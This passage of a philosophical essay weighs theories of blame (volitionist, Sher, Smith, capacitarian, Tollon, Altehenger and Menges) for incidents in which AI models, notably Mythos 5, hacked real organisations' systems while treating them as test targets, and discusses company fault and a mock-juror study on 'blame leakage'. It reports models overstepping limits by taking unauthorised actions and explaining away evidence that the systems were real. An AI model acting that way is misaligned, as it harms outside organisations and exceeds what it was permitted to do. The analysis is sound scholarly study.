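A volitionist would look for a knowing wrong and, finding none, would excuse both Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but not that the attack was unauthorised. It hardly ever questioned its assumption, so it never realised that it ought to check and then chose not to. The internal research model did check, but got the wrong answer.

Mythos 5 is a harder case. If it believed what it wrote, it resembles Rosen's wavering wrongdoer, who is ignorant by the time he acts. If it suspected that the systems were real, it knowingly ran a risk, and a volitionist can blame it. Ignorance does not excuse John for pressing the treadmill button if he would have pressed it anyway. The restarted runs suggest that Mythos 5 would have gone ahead despite considerable doubt, but not if it had been certain the systems were real, so its ignorance only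 partly explains its conduct.

Mythos 5's beliefs matter less on Sher's condition. The model had evidence that the systems were real. The standard comes from the duty not to break into other people's systems, and the company itself thinks a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised this was no longer an exercise. Sher judges whether an agent could have noticed by asking what would have happened in a range of alternative situations. Researchers can run these situations for a model, whereas we can only imagine them for Alessandra. The fresh copies suggest that Mythos 5 was able to read the evidence correctly.

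However, even after running the alternatives, we still do not know which ones count. The fresh copies had not spent hours working as if everything were simulated. In restarts from the middle of the incident, the internal research model usually failed to stop. If only those restarts count, Sher would have to say that the model lacked an ability it had just used. Levy's objection to Sher's test is therefore as strong here as it was in Alessandra's case.

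The lapse must also come from the agent's own psychology. Anthropic built a simulated exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three models faced the same situation, so the difference must come from them. This is better evidence that a lapse came from the agent than anyone has in Alessandra's case, though it comes from a simulation.

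Smith would ask what the conduct showed about each model's judgment. More than once, when Mythos 5 saw signs that the systems were real, it noted that its next step would work either way. It apparently gave great weight to finishing the task and little to whether anyone would be harmed. Opus 4.7 looks better in this respect. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so it evidently treated permission as a reason. But it seldom considered whether it had permission, much as someone may value a friend and still forget her birthday.

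Attacking what one takes to be a simulation shows no disregard for anyone. Most quality-of-will theorists would therefore excuse Mythos 5 if it believed what it wrote, and blame it more than the others if it did not. A capacitarian would ask whether each model should and could have known better. The false assurance in the prompt was at first a serious obstacle to knowing better, like the shrub hiding Ann's stop sign, but it excused the models less as contrary evidence accumulated. Mythos 5 also meets Albuquerque's stricter requirement that the agent be aware of some risk, because it had considered what the upload would mean on the real internet.

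The table assumes that the models can be responsible at all.

| Account | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volitionist | Has an excuse | Has an excuse if it believed what it wrote | Has an excuse |
| Sher | To blame if it should and could have seen that it lacked permission | To blame, if it could have read the evidence correctly | To blame until it stopped, if it could have noticed sooner |
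| Smith | To blame if not asking about permission showed too little concern | To blame, if its bias reflected how little it weighed the harm | Less to blame, since it looked into the question and then stopped |
| Quality of will | Has an excuse unless not asking showed indifference | Has an excuse only if it believed what it wrote | Has an excuse |
| Capacitarian | To blame if it could have been expected to check | To blame once the evidence outweighed the prompt | Perhaps to blame for misreading its own tests |

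The accounts differ most over Mythos 5, and the record does not establish what it believed. Volitionists and most quality-of-will theorists cannot judge it without knowing this, but Sher and the capacitarians can, because they do not excuse every sincere mistake.

### Causes outside the models

Much of the cause lay in the situation people had set up. Anthropic and Irregular had not properly checked the connections before the tests, and nobody monitored the logs as the tests ran. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released versions, which would have blocked the attacks. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

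Suppose a security firm hires a man to break into a training building and gives him the wrong address. He has a good excuse for forcing the door. His excuse weakens as he finds family photographs and unopened post, and it is nearly gone if he wonders whether someone lives there and then decides the photographs are props. The firm caused the break-in by giving him the address, and he caused it to continue by explaining away what he saw. Neither cause would have been enough by itself, so there is no obvious way to assign each a percentage.

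The models' tendencies also matter when nobody has connected them to the internet by accident. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

But the tendencies came from training, which Anthropic controlled. The company looked for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one, though more training aimed at the models' values seemed to reduce it. Alessandra's parents helped form her habits of attention, but they did not produce her for sale or test her for recklessness beforehand. So if the lapse is attributed to Mythos 5, the company may also have to answer for the training that gave the model those tendencies.

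### The company's own lapse

If the lapse is attributable to Mythos 5, people may reasonably call the model reckless, trust it less and expect similar conduct elsewhere. This does not imply that anyone should resent it or that Anthropic is less to blame, because one party's blame for a harm need not reduce another's. Two burglars who rob a house together can each be fully to blame. A manager who gives a dangerous job to a careless employee is at fault, however much blame the employee deserves. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is compatible with believing that the responsibility was shared.

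The company's failure was unwitting, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open until the July review. A volitionist must therefore find someone who knew a check was necessary and skipped it, and there may be no such person. In that case, a volitionist who excuses the models and the staff has nobody to blame for harm to three organisations, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Sher and the capacitarians are less likely to face one, since people who test hacking tools should and could have made sure the tests were sealed off.

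The company itself might also be to blame, as Courtenage thinks companies can be. Thompson objects that an organisation cannot care about people, and so cannot feel the guilt that blame is meant to produce. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, replies that blame does not depend on this. He imagines ACME Co., whose constitution prevents it from ever giving up profit for the environment. It destroys part of the Amazon rainforest, pollutes the groundwater and bribes officials. A villager who learns that the company could not have done otherwise is unlikely to think better of it.

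On accounts that require control, ACME Co. has an excuse, because it could not have acted for the right reasons. Piovarchy thinks the company is to blame because it treats the harm to the villagers as no reason to stop, which is an objectionable judgment even if the company could never have made a better one. He adds that the people who designed the company can be blameworthy too. His argument is persuasive about ACME Co., although some readers will suspect that the villager is really angry with the founders.

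Like Courtenage's comparison with companies, Piovarchy's account implies that a machine's lack of feelings does not by itself excuse it. His account gives less support to blaming anyone for a lapse, because ACME Co. knows what it is doing. He accepts that ACME's plea would be much more convincing if it had no idea that its chemical was poisonous. Nobody noticed the connection, but an attributionist would still have to ask whether Anthropic's failure to check it showed too little concern for outsiders.

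### Managing a machine or blaming it

Some philosophers think all the verdicts on the models rest on a mistake. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, follows Strawson in distinguishing excuses from exemptions. A passenger who spills coffee on his neighbour in turbulence is excused because the circumstances were abnormal. A small child is exempt because she is not yet the kind of agent people can fairly resent. People take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards those who are exempt, treating them as people to manage, train or protect.

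Tollon argues that AI systems are exempt from responsibility in all three senses. They care about nothing, so their conduct cannot reveal a character, and any values they stand for come from their designers. They can give technical explanations but not justifications, so they have no judgment for others to question. They also cannot weigh other people's interests, so they cannot show poor regard for anyone. If he is right, Mythos 5 does not need the false prompt as an excuse, because it is already exempt.

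Anthropic's response fits the objective attitude quite well. The company added new tests, monitoring and training, and isolated its systems more carefully, and none of this required anyone to resent a model. Tollon's reasons are less secure than his recommendation. Talbert would say that values can be an agent's own even if others put them there. Opus 4.7 attacked less often when it had clues that it lacked permission, which is at least a functional version of weighing a reason. Tollon was also writing about the systems of 2022. His claim about accountability depends on whether a machine can take up another's perspective, which is much of what people now dispute.

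Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask a different question, which is whether there is any use in blaming a machine. They consider only systems that act on something like beliefs and goals. Their argument is simple. Blame does several valuable things for people, and if it would still do enough of them when aimed at AI systems, people have some reason to blame those systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They go through the functions in turn:

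- Retribution would fail, because blame probably cannot harm a machine, and they doubt that retribution is valuable anyway.
- Changing behaviour could work if the system learned from blame or if a human supervisor reprogrammed it in response.
- Moral conversation need not include the wrongdoer. People still discuss the crimes of slaveholders who died long ago, and learn from doing so.
- Protest, as in the slaveholder's case, does not depend on what the wrongdoer can understand.
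- Signalling shows others which norms the blamer accepts, and shows victims that someone is on their side.
- Managing relationships means adjusting trust. An employer may stop relying on a butler who neglects the staff plan, and could treat a program that neglected it in the same way.

Employees of the security company whose data Mythos 5 reached could condemn the model's recklessness, warn others and refuse to use it. But complaining to the model would not change its weights. If they complained to Anthropic and it retrained the model, people would be responding to the blame. Protest and signalling would work at least as well if directed at Anthropic, which can apologise and pay. Altehenger and Menges have shown that blaming a machine can have a point, but the functions of blame that work best with machines hardly require the machine to be the target.

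Blame can also be useful when it is not deserved. Altehenger and Menges recognise this and answer that blaming the blameless is normally wrong because it hurts them, a reason that does not apply to a machine if blame cannot hurt it. This is a good answer if machines have no experiences, which Altehenger and Menges assume but others think uncertain.

They give three replies to the worry that blaming a machine will let its designer or manufacturer off too easily. The reason to blame the machine can be outweighed, so sometimes people should blame only the company. Sometimes no other agent is blameworthy. And sometimes the real culprit is out of reach when a victim needs immediate support. The third reply does not help much with the July incidents, since the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The first is right, but it leaves people to judge when blaming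 the machine has begun to protect the company. Tollon points to a related danger, that a company could design a system whose explanations satisfy its users while glossing over ethical problems in how it was made.

### Where jurors put the blame

In court, fault usually has to add up to 100%, so any share assigned to a machine reduces somebody else's. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 people in the United States to act as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or the deletion of business data, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

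Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. They did so in 97 of 389 usable answers. Whether participants blamed the system had little to do with how much they thought everyday AI systems have minds. One participant gave the system 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no separate fault in the company, which had not been directly involved. People who object to blaming machines worry about this kind of answer.

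Three jurors who began with identical answers about the manuscript show how differently the system's share could move:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | none allowed |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | none allowed |
| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | none allowed |

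Juror A moved the whole 15% to the deployer. Juror B kept the other three parties in roughly their original proportions, so each share grew a little. Juror C gave the deployer less than before and the victim much more.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the system's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. On their absolute measure, the deployer should take the whole share, as Juror A thought, and blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. On their proportional measure, only shifts beyond Juror B's kind of rescaling count, and blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

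The absolute measure assumes that a company should answer for everything its system does, as an employer often must for an employee. That is a reasonable legal policy, but jurors who disagree with it are not mistaken. In two of the researchers' stories, the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm. There was also no comparison group that simply answered twice, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts. And because the shares had to total 100%, nobody could say that the system and the company were both fully to blame.

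Even so, the results complicate the worry that blaming the machine lets companies off. Some people do blame the machine instead of the company, but when they can't, the machine's share of the blame does not reliably go back to the company, and part of it often goes to the user or the victim. Nguyen and colleagues propose that careless deployers and users of generative AI should each be liable for the victim's full damages, so that the victim could collect everything from the richer one. They admit that this would not help when jurors move the machine's share to the victim alone, because the victim would then be entitled to less.
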